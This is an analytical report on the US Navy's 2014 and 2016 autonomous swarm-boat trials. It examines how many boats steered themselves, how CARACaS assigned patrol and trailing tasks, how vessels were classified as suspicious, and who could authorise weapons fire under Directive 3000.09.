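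Eight and five make 13, and they match the numbers of boats that intercepted and stayed behind in the French agency's report. The Christian Science Monitor also reports that "as many as eight" broke away. Two more Navy captions support the match. A 13 August caption carried by NDU Press describes four HSMSTs moving to blocking positions, and a 14 August caption carried by Federal News Network describes eight doing the same. The boats that swarmed therefore seem to have been mostly or entirely target boats.

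This makes the question of remote control more important, because if people were steering the target boats remotely, they were steering the boats in the manoeuvre that ONR advertised as autonomous.

Baker, a journalist for the trade website Naval Technology, gives a different account from most of the press. She writes that five USVs worked together to escort the ship and then swarm round the threat, while interacting with "manned and remote-controlled vessels in a fleet of up to 13". On her account, the five autonomous boats did the swarming and the rest of the fleet worked with them. She does not name a source for the number five.

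| Source | Boats | Who or what steered them |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Naval Research, October 2014 | Up to 13 | "Either autonomous or remote control" |
| Defense One, article | Up to 13 with the CARACaS kit | Autonomous or remote control |
| Defense One, photo caption | 8 HSMSTs and 5 other USVs | Not given |
| NDU Press, caption of 13 August | 4 HSMSTs | "Remotely operated" |
| Federal News Network, caption of 14 August | 8 HSMSTs | Up to 13 boats autonomous or under remote control |
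| Baker | 5 USVs in a fleet of up to 13 | 5 worked together; others had crews or remote control |
| Defense Daily, December 2016 | 13 | Each boat decided alone whether to escort or encircle |

Some of this conflict disappears if we count the boats carrying CARACaS separately from the boats it was steering. Klunder told reporters that 13 patrol craft had CARACaS for the trial. The captions describe up to 13 boats "using" CARACaS, but the same sentence includes boats under remote control. So all 13 could have carried the kit while software steered only some of them. The count may also have changed from run to run, as the phrase "as many as" suggests.

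There is decent evidence that the target boats steered themselves at least part of the time. Klunder said the Navy was "not talking about people having to drive with toggle switches", and he claimed that one person now did a job that had needed 40. Neither remark makes sense if eight sailors were each steering a target boat by remote control. Two years later, ONR officials also told Defense Daily that all 13 boats had made decisions in the 2014 trial.

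ONR, however, had good reason to announce 13 autonomous boats if it had 13, yet it added "or remote control". The images whose captions describe a particular craft as operating "autonomously" show the harbour security boat and the 7-metre and 11-metre inflatables, but no target boats.

Most likely, up to 13 uncrewed boats took part, and five of them ran autonomously. The eight target boats probably had CARACaS but relied on remote control for some or all of the trial. The figure of five is more certain than the rest, though no published list shows which boat ran in which mode. "Remote control" could also mean that a person picked a position for each target boat and the software steered it there. CARACaS accepts waypoints, and a caption writer might reasonably call such a boat remotely operated.

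### What the boats chose and what people chose for them

According to The Christian Science Monitor, Brizzolara said that once the boats were alerted to a threat, they could decide for themselves how to move. They could surround the other vessel or block its path, depending on how it and other nearby vessels moved. They planned their own routes and speeds and avoided each other. Government Technology reported that they also avoided dozens of ships and obstacles on the river.

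Brizzolara compared this to the work of a human boat pilot, which CARACaS now did for several boats together. People still decided where the boats went and why, as someone other than the pilot usually does.

The organisers had planned for a ship to escort and an intruder to intercept, and they supplied the intruder. The aircrew pointed it out. Engineers had written the manoeuvres in general form before the trial. "We've designed team behaviors," Brizzolara told reporters, according to Tucker. He said the logic came from the Navy's concepts of operations, which are broad outlines of how a mission should go, and that basing it on the more detailed tactics and procedures sailors follow was "a future goal".

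It is less clear who chose which boats would leave the ship. SBS reports that eight boats "were ordered to investigate", without saying who gave the order. Defense Daily reports that each boat decided on its own whether to escort or encircle. A shared rule can keep boats that decide separately from all chasing the enemy or all staying with the ship.

ONR hasn't published the rule that decided which boats left the ship. One possibility is that, after an alert, the eight boats nearest the enemy go and the rest stay. If each boat calculates the distances for all 13 from the same information, they all get the same list, and exactly eight leave without negotiating. If their information differs, two boats might both rank themselves eighth, so nine leave and the ship has four escorts. If each ranks the other eighth, only seven go. With a rule like this, the boats would need to share one accurate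 picture, which ONR's researchers had found hard to achieve.

The target boats may have gone while the others stayed because people had assigned the roles in advance, or because a rule sent the boats nearest the enemy. The Defense One caption places the target boats in front, so if the enemy appeared ahead, a rule based on distance would have picked the same eight. One run with the enemy coming from behind would have distinguished between these explanations. If the target boats still went, someone had probably assigned them the job.

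JPL wrote that the 2016 software, which could identify on its own which tasks needed doing, showed "higher levels of autonomy and more complex cooperation than previous on-water exercises". This suggests that in the James River trial, CARACaS mainly carried out tasks that people had defined.

### Was it choreographed?

Tucker wrote that the video of the trial looks like choreography, "a description the Navy pushes back against", but he does not quote an official on the point. He himself explains that the boats planned quickly as circumstances changed, which he compares to a human brain responding to danger.

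The Navy's denial that the boats were choreographed is believable if choreography means that engineers fixed each boat's track in advance. A boat following a fixed track on a river with other traffic would eventually hit something. CARACaS had been recalculating courses to avoid moving vessels for several years, so engineers had little need to write fixed tracks. This argument is stronger for the five boats that probably steered themselves than for the eight target boats.

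The word is fair if it means that people planned the performance, since they chose the enemy, the order of events and the general form of the response. The boats could adjust their movements to the enemy within that plan, but in 2014 the enemy may not have moved, which would have left them little to adjust to. Popular Science described the boats as moving in unison, which either good software or a good script would produce.

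Position logs from several runs of the same scenario would help show whether the boats chose their own routes. Boats on fixed tracks would follow nearly the same path each time, apart from the effects of wind and current, while boats choosing their own routes would take a different path when a barge was in the way. The logs should show those boats turning soon after their sensors detected the barge.

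A better test would include surprises. Somebody outside the project could choose where the enemy appeared and let its driver move freely, without telling the engineers beforehand. They could also stop one of the swarm's boats halfway through. Eight boats in a ring cover 45 degrees each, so losing one leaves a gap of 90. Software that responds to the situation should spread the other seven out to about 51 degrees each, while a script would leave the gap. The swarm could easily lose a boat in service, because ONR designed each one to shut down if it lost contact with its supervisor.

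Confirming that the boats were autonomous would also require the record of radio commands. A sailor on a command ship could take control of any boat at any moment, and a takeover might not be visible on video. Outsiders can't check for one without the mission logs. Neither ONR nor JPL seems to have published the number of runs, failed runs or successful encirclements.

ONR called the demonstrations a success, but without the number of runs, it is hard to know how reliable the boats were. A system that fails in a quarter of its runs would still complete ten in a row without a failure about 6% of the time. It would complete thirty in a row less than once in 5,000 attempts, so thirty clean runs would be much stronger evidence of reliability.

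## How did four boats share out a harbour patrol in 2016?

The James River boats faced only one enemy vessel, so they never had to divide between targets. In the second trial, which JPL calls USV Swarm II, four boats guarded a stretch of open water, and in some runs two intruders entered it. Binus University's *U.S. Navy's Drone Boat Swarm Practices Harbor Defense*, which reposts the opening of a news article, gives the area as 4 by 4 nautical miles. An even split would give each boat a square of 2 by 2 nautical miles, which takes six minutes to cross at 20 knots.

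The number of autonomous boats is much clearer for 2016 than for 2014. According to a photo caption in All Hands (2016), the Navy's magazine, "a total of four boats" ran on CARACaS and operated autonomously at Joint Expeditionary Base Little Creek-Fort Story in Virginia Beach. None of the accounts mentions remote-controlled boats in the group. Defense Daily lists JPL among the participants, along with several Navy organisations, laboratories at Johns Hopkins and Penn State, and two companies.

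The 2016 trial's advance was in how the boats planned, though Breaking Defense's *Swarm 2* points out that it looks less ambitious than the 2014 trial, with fewer boats and a fixed area instead of a moving ship.

### From reacting alike to planning together

In 2014 the boats pooled their sensor data, but each chose its own action. Because they all ran the same software, they tended to react to a threat in the same way. Breaking Defense compares this to small children playing football, who all chase the ball and leave the goal empty. Defense One's *The US Navy’s Autonomous Swarm Boats Can Now Decide What to Attack* (2016) makes the same criticism, that one threatening vessel might attract the whole swarm and leave an opening for another.

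Brizzolara said only that the older software might have sent every boat after the first target. This seems to conflict with the James River trial, in which five boats stayed with the Relentless. But if the software had a rule that sent the nearest eight boats, it could have worked against one enemy and still failed against two. The accounts of 2014 describe no run with two enemies that would have shown such a failure.

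### Patrol, Track, Inspect and Trail

The 2014 software had two team behaviours, escorting a ship and attacking a threat, according to Breaking Defense. The 2016 software had four, which Wolf and colleagues name in the abstract of their paper:

- **Patrol:** find every vessel that enters the area.
- **Track:** keep a record of where each of those vessels is.
- **Inspect:** examine a vessel to infer what it intends.
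- **Trail:** follow a vessel that seems suspicious.

Breaking Defense lists "classify" where the engineers have Inspect, but the job is the same.

The 2016 behaviours, such as trailing a vessel, were much larger units than those in JPL's 2008 design, which were small controllers that scored possible actions. A boat trailing a vessel still needs small controllers to avoid collisions and hold its distance. Breaking Defense presents the "behavior engine" as new in 2016, although JPL had described one in 2008. The new part was probably the collection of larger behaviours, which programmers could extend without rewriting the rest. Brizzolara hoped each future mission would use the behaviours it needed from a large library.

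The four jobs take up different amounts of a boat's time. A boat can track a vessel by radar from a mile or two away while it keeps patrolling. To inspect or trail a vessel, it has to leave its patrol and follow it, which leaves the group short of boats.

### How the software drew up the list of jobs

In the 2008 design, CASPER received goals from outside and planned how to meet them. For Swarm II, Wolf and colleagues write, CARACaS was also responsible for "recognizing what tasks needed to be accomplished, given the current state of the world". It listed the tasks using the shared world model and updated the list when a vessel appeared or disappeared, or when a patrol boat broke down or became unavailable.

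An invented half-hour shows what this involves:

| Time | Change in the world model | Change in the list of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Four working boats, no contacts | Patrol the whole area |
| 10:05 | A vessel enters from the east | Add tracking and inspecting it |
| 10:12 | The inspecting boat classifies it as suspicious | Replace inspecting with trailing |
| 10:20 | The trailing boat's engine overheats | Give the trailing to another boat |
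| 10:35 | The vessel leaves the area | Remove tracking and trailing |

Nobody has to send a command at any of these times. If the software only carried out jobs that people assigned, a sailor would have to notice the vessel at 10:05 and order a boat to inspect it, then notice the engine trouble at 10:20 and send a replacement.

People still decided what kinds of job there were, by writing into the software that an unknown vessel in the area needs inspecting and a suspicious one needs trailing. The software then found the cases to which those rules applied. It could decide that a particular motorboat needed inspecting, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it could decide that inspecting vessels was the wrong way to protect a harbour.

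A job list drawn from the world model also contains the model's mistakes. Breaking Defense explains that software which can't tell when two sensors are detecting the same object will count it twice. Suppose two patrol boats each report a contact, and the reported positions are 80 metres apart. If there is one vessel but the software records two, it sends two boats to inspect it and leaves only two on patrol. If there are two vessels but the software merges them, it sends one boat, and the second vessel may never be inspected. The second mistake is more dangerous because neither the job list nor the supervisor's screen would show that a vessel was missing.

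### One intrusion, step by step

The Office of Naval Research describes a single intrusion in its release, and the engineers' abstract explains some of the software's role. An unknown vessel enters the area, and a patrolling boat's sensors detect it. The contact goes into the boats' shared world model, and the software adds the task of inspecting it. The boats then decide together which of them will approach.

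Neither ONR nor the engineers' abstract gives the rule for choosing the boat. *Swarms of Pirates* (Vander Hook, Seto and colleagues, 2022) reviews other researchers' experiments in which three boats patrolled a harbour and the software gave each interception to the boat with the shortest travel time. Joshua Vander Hook also co-wrote the Swarm II paper, so the JPL team may well have known of this rule, but that doesn't show they used it.

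To see how the rule would work with four boats, suppose that each one starts in the middle of its own quarter of the area and travels at 20 knots. The first intruder enters about halfway up the eastern edge. A few minutes later, a second comes in from the north. These travel times are invented, but they fit an area of 4 miles by 4:

| Boat's quarter | Minutes to the first intruder | Minutes to the second intruder |
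|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 9 | 5 |
| Northeast | 4 | 3 |
| Southwest | 10 | 10 |
| Southeast | 5 | 9 |

The northeast boat goes to the first intruder because it can get there soonest. The rule uses time instead of distance because boats differ in speed, and Wolf and colleagues describe the Swarm II teams as heterogeneous. A 30-knot boat 1.8 miles away arrives in 3.6 minutes, while a 20-knot boat 1.5 miles away takes 4.5 minutes.

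On the way, the chosen boat avoids other traffic and follows the rules of the road, using the kind of local steering that JPL had already tested on single boats. Once close enough, it inspects the vessel and classifies it as harmless or suspicious. The boat trails a suspicious vessel but can return to its patrol if the vessel is harmless.

The accounts differ on how many boats took part at this point. Brizzolara told Defense Daily that the group assigned one boat to track and trail each intruder. According to ONR's release, the approaching boat also communicated with others "to assist in tracking and trailing the unknown vessel". Another All Hands caption, dated 30 September, describes more than one boat closing in on "a contact of interest". The trial included several scenarios, so the accounts may describe different runs. Another possibility is that the other boats in ONR's account tracked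 the vessel by radar without leaving their patrols.

Meanwhile the northeast quarter has no boat. ONR says that the others continued to patrol, but not whether they moved to cover the gap. If they split the area evenly, each would have 5.3 square miles to watch instead of 4. If they stayed where they were, a vessel entering at the northeast corner would be more than nine minutes from the nearest boat, compared with about four minutes when the northeast boat was there. Good radar might detect the vessel from across the area, but a boat would still need more than nine minutes to reach it.

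### A second intruder

Some runs used two intruders, Brizzolara said, according to Breaking Defense. The boats assigned one of the four to the first intruder, and the other three kept patrolling. When the second intruder arrived, another boat went after it, leaving two on patrol.

In the invented example, the northeast boat is again the quickest to reach the second intruder, but it is already trailing the first. The software leaves it there and sends the northwest boat, which arrives after five minutes. With hindsight, it would have been better to send the southeast boat to the first intruder. It would have arrived one minute later than the northeast boat did, but the northeast boat could then have reached the second intruder in three minutes instead of five.

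The software had no advance information that a second vessel was coming, but it could have allowed for the possibility. For example, if most traffic came from the north, it could have given priority to keeping the northeast boat in place. Wolf, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *D-MATADOR*, a poster on later research at JPL and Stanford, call this predictive allocation. Their aim was to minimise the expected response time to both present and future tasks. They compare it with auctions between robots, which can handle a mixed team and run without a central computer but don't plan for tasks that have yet to arise. The poster cites the Swarm II paper but doesn't describe what the 2016 software did.

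Breaking Defense reports that the boats could "even hold forces in reserve". If that means planning ahead, the runs with two intruders are weak evidence for it. With four boats, any rule that sends one to each intruder leaves two unused, whether or not the software has considered a third intruder. A better test would be a run in which the quickest boat stayed back to guard the most likely way in.

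A third and fourth intruder would occupy the remaining boats if the group kept sending one to each. An attacker could exploit this by sending in a few decoys that behaved suspiciously before the real attack boat. The software would then have to rank its jobs and perhaps abandon one vessel to inspect another. JPL lists this ability, "adaptive/multi-objective prioritization", among the aims of its work on uncrewed vessels. The published accounts describe no run with more than two intruders.

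### Two ways to agree on a boat

The boats can use an auction to apply the shortest-travel-time rule together. The northeast boat bids four minutes, the southeast boat bids five, and the lowest bid wins. An MIT memo on software for marine robots describes auctions of this kind, in which a program on each vehicle registers for the tasks it can do and works out the vehicle's bid. *Developing Autonomy for Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (Gupta, 2013) summarises a related method, based on contracts, for a team of boats guarding a valuable asset from hostile boats among civilian traffic.

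In the other method, each boat calculates all four travel times itself, without bids, and goes if its own is the shortest. The James River boats may have done this with distances. Vander Hook and colleagues used a similar method for Navy target boats, which had to change places in a formation at high speed. The boats shared only their operating mode, position and velocity, three to ten times a second, and each boat's software inferred the others' plans.

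These methods fail in different ways. In an auction, each boat needs to know only its own travel time, which it can judge better than the other boats can. If the radio drops the northeast boat's bid, the southeast boat wins and the inspection starts a minute late. If it drops the announcement of the winner, perhaps no boat goes. When every boat calculates the assignments itself, no announcement is needed, but the boats need matching information. Breaking Defense reports that ONR designed its boats to use as little bandwidth as possible. Either method would suit that design because the messages can be short.

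*Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) reports a trial of this sort of allocation on the Charles River in Massachusetts, in which seven small uncrewed boats guarded a 16-foot vessel against two intruders. One intruder was a robot on a fixed course, and a person drove the other and could attack at will. An intruder entered the patrol region five times, and each time the boats with the lowest cost chose to intercept, which is the same choice a central computer would have made. Five intrusions are few, and the researchers were testing their own method, but they published the costs for each boat, so readers can check whether the right ones went.

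Choosing the closest boat is still common. In *HavocAI USVs With SAIC Routers Escort Army Ship in Exercises* (Burgess, 2026), the head of a company that makes uncrewed boats describes six of them escorting an Army ship, with the closest one reacting to an approaching vessel.

### Was human intervention "never required"?

Wolf and colleagues write that "human intervention was never required in the loop to task USVs during mission execution". Tasking a boat means giving it a job, such as inspecting a particular vessel. The claim doesn't cover people's choice of the area and the rules before the mission, or any decision to use force.

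The statement would also be true if a supervisor had stepped in during one run to save time, as long as the software could have managed without the help, because the statement covers only help that was "required". The engineers add that their system supported a supervisor, who monitored the mission and handled exceptions.

The operator could also change what the boats did without assigning them jobs directly. According to Breaking Defense, the operator could override the software and mark a contact as friend or foe. If the software had classified a fishing boat as harmless and the operator marked it as hostile, the software would presumably add a job to trail it and choose a boat to do so.

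The word "tasking" can also mislead. Paul Lwin, whose company HavocAI makes the boats in the Army exercise, told a reporter that "the only kind of humans involved are in tasking", according to Federal Times' *Autonomous surface vessels to join Pentagon’s global C2 network* (2025). He probably meant giving the whole group a mission, such as watching a stretch of sea, while the JPL engineers meant giving individual boats their jobs. That would explain why his claim seems to be the reverse of theirs. People gave the Swarm II boats their mission too.

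The claim comes from the engineers who built the software. The boats plausibly did divide the work themselves, since methods for doing so had already been published, but it is harder to know how well they did it. The abstract doesn't give the number of runs or intrusions, how often the software chose an unsuitable boat, or how often a supervisor corrected something. The Coast Guard observed the trial, but none of the published accounts quotes its observers.

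Vander Hook and colleagues report that JPL's later work on target boats faced a harder test, in which the Navy's testers included formations, speeds and manoeuvres that they had left out of the requirements they gave the engineers. Testers of a harbour patrol could similarly keep the number of intruders and their entry points secret, then check whether the boat that went was the one that could have arrived first.

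## Who judged whether a vessel was suspicious?

Sending the quickest boat to an unknown vessel only helps if something can judge the vessel when the boat arrives. Accounts of the trials use words like "identify" and "classify" for three different judgements.

Suppose a fishing boat strays into the patrol area while following a shoal. Detection is noticing that something is there, perhaps from a radar echo two miles away moving at 6 knots. Classification from imagery is working out from camera pictures what kind of vessel it is, here a fishing boat. Judging intent is working out what the people aboard plan to do, here catch fish.

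Software might detect a boat but mistake it for a tug, or recognise a fishing boat but wrongly label it suspicious. The Office of Naval Research wrote that the 2016 boats would "classify it as harmless or suspicious", using the usual word for recognising vessel types to describe a judgement about intent.

### From a helicopter crew to a camera

In 2014, people decided which vessel was hostile before the boats did anything. The organisers had assigned one vessel to play the enemy and the helicopter crew pointed it out, so the software only had to find it. Defense One wrote two years later that a human had to tell the boats which vessel to swarm.

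In 2016 the software did more of the work:

| Judgement | James River, 2014 | Chesapeake Bay, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Is something there? | Helicopter crew, then the boats' radar and infrared sensors | The patrolling boats' sensors |
| What kind of vessel is it? | No account describes the boats doing this | CARACaS, from images |
| What does it mean to do? | The organisers and the helicopter crew | CARACaS, which labelled it harmless or suspicious by unpublished criteria |

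The last entry is the hardest to interpret. Wolf and colleagues write that the boats inspected vessels "to infer intent" and trailed the suspect ones. Defense One describes the new ability in 2016 more narrowly, as "enhanced vessel classification", which used images to separate friend from foe. The boats could also evaluate threats by behaviour, such as how close a vessel was getting to a port or a ship, but the 2016 tests did not demonstrate this.

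If Defense One is right, the boats inferred intent from appearance, probably by comparing an unknown vessel with pictures of vessels that people had listed as threats. The article mentions a "threat library" to which new images and behaviours can be added. Somebody who adds a picture of a speedboat to such a library decides, perhaps months before any encounter, that boats like it are suspicious, and the software then only checks whether the boat it encounters looks like the picture.

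Wolf and colleagues may have been describing the purpose of the Inspect behaviour rather than how it classified vessels in the trial. They give no criteria for "suspect" in their abstract.

The organisers also knew in advance which vessels should be judged suspicious. A photo caption from the Office of Naval Research demonstration describes scenarios "designed to identify, trail or track a target of interest". If every unknown vessel in the area was a planned intruder, software that labelled them all suspicious would have been right every time. A test of whether the software could tell the difference also needed harmless unknown vessels, preferably of the same model as the intruders' boats. None of the main accounts describes a vessel that the boats inspected and let go.

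### How software recognised a boat

JPL's *Algorithm for Advanced CDAS for USV Autonomy* describes a camera system that JPL was developing for this job. (CDAS stands for Contact Detection and Analysis System.) The system processed visible and infrared images from all around the boat. Its software was to detect each contact, track it to estimate its velocity, and then classify it by type. JPL dates its sample picture of the software labelling boats to June 2014, two months before the James River trial.

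JPL's page doesn't explain how the labelling worked, but Morris, Aha and colleagues described a method of this kind in another Navy-funded study, *Learning and Leveraging Context for Maritime Threat Analysis* (2012). They used webcam video of the harbour at Annapolis, Maryland, and picked 95 example pictures of water taxis, cabin cruisers, sailboats and small inflatables. For each picture they trained a small classifier to tell that boat from thousands of other images. The software then moved a window across every frame, scored the window's contents against each example, and combined overlapping matches into one detection.

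The software did badly, with a mean average precision of 0.085 across the four types of boat. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is high when software finds most boats of a type without many false detections. The same method had scored 0.227 on a standard test with 20 kinds of everyday object. The software scored 0.34 on water taxis, which have a distinctive canopy, but only 0.014 on cabin cruisers and 0.05 on inflatables, the type of boat that ONR was fitting with CARACaS.

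In many of the errors, the software found a vessel but mistook a motorboat or sailboat for a cabin cruiser. Small waves also set off the detectors, sometimes with very high scores. This was a preliminary test with a slightly out-of-focus webcam, and ONR had four more years to improve on it, so the results show how hard the problem was in 2012, not how well the 2016 boats did.

Training images were also scarce. In *VAIS*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2015) released more than 1,000 paired visible and infrared ship images, which they called the first public collection of its kind. Michael Wolf of JPL, who led the Swarm II paper, was a co-author.

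Brizzolara told Defense One that his team had looked at a fairly large number of target-recognition methods and that adapting them to the sea "was not straightforward". He said they eventually found one that "works very well", but he didn't say which method it was or how often it was wrong.

Published results from 2025 and 2026 are much better, but they come from shore cameras and satellites and don't measure what the trial boats could do. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, trained software to spot uncrewed attack boats from the shore. Depending on the detector, it found 91–96% of undisguised boats, and both found and correctly classified 84–96%. He had only 261 pictures of such boats.

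For satellite radar, *Maritime object classification with SAR imagery using quantum kernel methods* (2025) cites a system designed for fishing vessels that was about 90% accurate and beat all 33 methods its developers compared it with. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) reports an F1 score, which combines misses and false detections, of 0.965 out of 1 for recognising bulk carriers in satellite pictures. The score for cargo ships was 0.95, but the test included only two of them, compared with 37 bulk carriers, which is too few for a reliable score.

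### A fishing boat may not be fishing

Even if the camera software correctly identified the strayed vessel as a fishing boat, that would not show whether the people aboard were fishing, lost, smuggling cigarettes or carrying a bomb, because the hull looks the same in each case.

Reifschneider recounts that Houthi forces in the Red Sea used fishing boats as camouflage in confirmed attacks and put dummies on some of their uncrewed boats to make them look crewed. A threat library that treats fishing boats as harmless lets such attackers through, but if it lists them as threats, the patrol has to trail the local fishing fleet.

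A vessel's type is still strong evidence where the likely attackers use a distinctive patrol boat that no local fisherman owns. Type also matters for the rules of the road. Johns Hopkins APL's *Uncrewed Surface Vessel Perception* describes recognition software for swarming boats that its developers judged accurate enough for passing other ships safely, but software can meet that standard without being able to identify threats.

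A vessel's movement is better evidence of intent than its shape, but it is also ambiguous. Automated systems of the period mostly used an electronic fence, which alerted a sailor when a vessel came within a set distance. A fishing boat that had strayed too close would set off the alarm as readily as an attacker.

In *Maritime Threat Detection Using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2012), Auslander, Gupta and Aha tried to improve threat detection using recordings from a 2010 exercise in San Diego Bay. Two uncrewed boats had escorted a ship while people in two other boats periodically pretended to attack it. The researchers labelled each vessel as attacking, cruising or escaping in every ten-second step, based on its movement. They trained software on a few features, including the vessel's distance from the ship and whether it was getting closer. Their best method gave weights to simple rules,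 such as that a vessel attacking ten seconds ago is probably still attacking.

The software caught every attack step in both sets of recordings. The researchers had marked the attacks by how they looked, so the software learned to recognise attacks that looked obvious. It would classify a bomber who drifted up slowly like a garbage boat as cruising until very late.

Reifschneider's software flagged vessels that moved in ways unusual for their apparent type. For example, it flagged an apparent pleasure boat if the boat closed on the protected site at more than 10.9 knots. In simulated attacks within four nautical miles, this rule caught 94–95% of boats that came straight in at 15 or 20 knots. It caught only 27% of boats that did 20 knots but spiralled inwards, steering 60 degrees off the direct line, although this route was about twice as long. Reifschneider had to simulate the attacks because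 nobody has released tracks of real ones.

### Why most suspects would be harmless

Attackers are rare, so even an accurate classifier will flag mostly harmless vessels. Suppose that 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, and that the software correctly classifies 95% of hostile vessels and 95% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and the software flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless vessels, or 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged vessels, about 2%, are hostile.

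The general formula is

share of flagged vessels that are hostile = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the proportion of all contacts that are hostile, s is the proportion of hostile vessels that the software flags, and f is the proportion of harmless vessels that it flags by mistake. Raising s from 95% to 100% hardly changes the answer, which stays at about 2%. Cutting f from 5% to 0.1% raises it to about half. Anyone who wants the word "suspicious" to mean much in a busy harbour therefore needs software that is almost never wrong about harmless boats.

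This problem is hard to see in a trial because the organisers supply the intruders. If half of the vessels that enter the area are hostile, 95% of the vessels flagged by software with the same error rates will be hostile. So boats could label every vessel correctly in a short trial and still flag mostly harmless vessels in service.

The San Diego recordings show the effect. In one set, attacks made up 3.8% of the ten-second observations, and 42% of the best method's alarms were correct. In the other, attacks made up 1.5%, and only 11% of the alarms were correct. (The column headings in the results table appear to be swapped, so these pairings rely on the score of a dummy rule that called everything an attack.) The rarity of attacks, which Auslander and colleagues suspected was the cause, explains only part of the drop. Their figures imply that the method wrongly flagged about 5.5% of harmless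 observations in the first set and about 12% in the second. If the error rate had stayed at 5.5%, about 22% of the alarms in the second set would have been correct.

Reifschneider's more recent software has the same problem. His two movement checks together flagged 4.9% of ordinary encounters, but 12.3% of those with pleasure boats, the most likely disguise for a fast attacker. If 1 pleasure boat in 1,000 were hostile and came straight in at 20 knots, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged pleasure boats would be hostile.

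A second opinion helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If another patrol boat also judged each flagged vessel with 95% accuracy, about 27% of the vessels flagged by both boats would be hostile. JPL has worked on analysing distant vessels from several boats' viewpoints, which should help when the first boat had a bad angle or glare on its lens. It won't help much when a harmless boat resembles one in the threat library, because the two will look alike from other angles too.

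### What the label set off

In 2016, when a vessel was labeled suspicious, a boat trailed it. The published accounts describe the boats following vessels, and Motherboard reported that the demonstration boats had no machine guns, although Defense One wrote in its headline that the boats could "decide what to attack".

Trailing a fisherman by mistake is much less serious than shooting at him, so a patrol that only trails suspects can tolerate many more false alarms, up to a limit set by its number of boats. If a harbour has 200 harmless visits a day and the software wrongly flags 5% of them, the boats have ten false suspects to trail each day. Four boats could manage that if the suspects arrived hours apart, but if five arrived together on a Saturday morning, nobody would be following one of them.

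A supervisor probably did not have to confirm that a vessel was suspicious before a boat acted. ONR says the boats classified vessels as a group. Once they labeled a vessel suspicious, trailing it became a task, and according to the engineers, the boats did not need anyone to assign their tasks.

A person might still have confirmed that a vessel was suspicious if engineers didn't count this as "tasking", since the person would only be adding information and the software would still assign the boat. This seems unlikely, because JPL claimed that the software needed no operator in the loop. ONR officials also told WorkBoat that the software could detect a potential intruder and decide to follow it.

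The supervisor could still correct a label by marking the contact as friend or foe. None of the public accounts reports the software's error rate in the trial or whether anybody used this option, so outsiders can't tell whether the software got a label right or the supervisor corrected it.

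## Who decided to confront a vessel, and who could fire?

In 2016 a boat followed any vessel that CARACaS had labelled suspicious, and no account describes it doing more than that. But on the James River in 2014, the boats closed in on a vessel, surrounded it and broadcast warnings, and at least one of them carried a machine gun. The Navy said clearly that a sailor would decide whether to shoot, but it said much less about who made the earlier decisions.

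### From the approach to the first shot

| Step | What happened in 2014 | Who decided, according to the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Eight boats left the ship | A helicopter crew chose the vessel. Accounts disagree on whether somebody then ordered the boats to go or each boat decided for itself |
| Block | Boats moved between the vessel and the ship | The boats, according to Brizzolara, though a Navy caption calls some of them "remotely operated" |
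| Encircle | Boats surrounded the vessel | The boats, with the same doubt |
| Warn | Boats flashed lights and broadcast warnings | Nobody in particular |
| Use a non-lethal weapon | Apparently nobody did | Nobody in particular |
| Fire | Nobody did | A sailor |

The accounts are clearest about the last step, firing, which didn't happen. Tucker writes that the boats "blast warnings via loudspeaker", which could mean a recording that starts when a boat gets close enough or a sailor speaking from a command ship. The two would look the same on video, but the difference would matter to a skipper whose engine had failed, because a recording couldn't respond to an explanation.

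If the supervisor had done nothing, the self-steering boats would still have approached and surrounded the vessel, but no gun would have fired. The supervisor was therefore on the loop for the first three steps, at least with those boats, and in the loop for the last.

### What the boats carried

Officials told reporters about four kinds of payload: a .50-calibre machine gun, flashing lights, loud sound and microwave directed energy. Smithsonian magazine's *Who Needs a Driver?* says some of the escorts had loudspeakers, others had flashing lights and another had the machine gun. But Popular Science mentions more than one machine gun, so the number of armed boats is uncertain.

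The purpose of the microwave device is also unclear. Tucker calls it a "heat ray", which usually means a beam that drives people back by painfully heating their skin. Popular Science calls it a high-powered microwave weapon, which usually means one that damages electronics, such as an engine's controls. A sailor might be willing to stop an engine from a distance but much less willing to cause pain to everybody on deck.

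The lights and loudspeakers are the only payloads that any account describes in use. According to Defense One, Klunder said the aim was to demonstrate swarming, but that remotely operated boats could also have fired on the intruder, which implies that they didn't. No account says whether the gun was loaded. Bullets from a .50-calibre gun can travel several kilometres, and the river had ordinary traffic on it, so live fire would have been surprising.

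### The sailor's decision

The Office of Naval Research wrote that the boats would be able to "detect, deter or destroy" attackers, and that any weapons fire "would need to be initiated by a Sailor supervising the mission". Klunder also told reporters, "There is a human in the loop, the Sailor will make the decision."

These statements describe how the Navy meant to use the boats. Nobody fired during the trial on the James River, so it did not show how the sailor would receive a request to shoot, what the screen would display, or how long the decision would take.

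The statements also allow two different arrangements. Defense One reports that a sailor "operating a boat remotely" controlled the weapons. The sailor might take over one boat, steer it, aim its gun and fire. Alternatively, the boat might keep steering itself while the sailor presses a button to approve a shot the software has lined up. ONR's phrase "supervising the mission" fits the second arrangement better. Both satisfy the rule, but in the first a person has chosen where the shot comes from and has watched the target while doing so.

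### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2012 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 was in force during both trials. It did not always require a human to make the decision to fire a US military robot's weapons, though Smithsonian magazine said it did when explaining the sailor's role.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, picks and attacks its own targets without "further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported when the directive came out. It set out how the department could develop and use such weapons rather than banning them. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it required senior officials to approve most weapons that would choose their own targets. The word "appropriate"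 allows the level to vary with the weapon and the situation.

The department replaced this text in January 2023 with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A Pentagon official called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. It kept the central requirement about human judgment and, as Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the requirement that people use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The new text dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but it defines an operator as a person. It also added the department's 2020 principles on artificial intelligence and set up a working group to advise on reviews.

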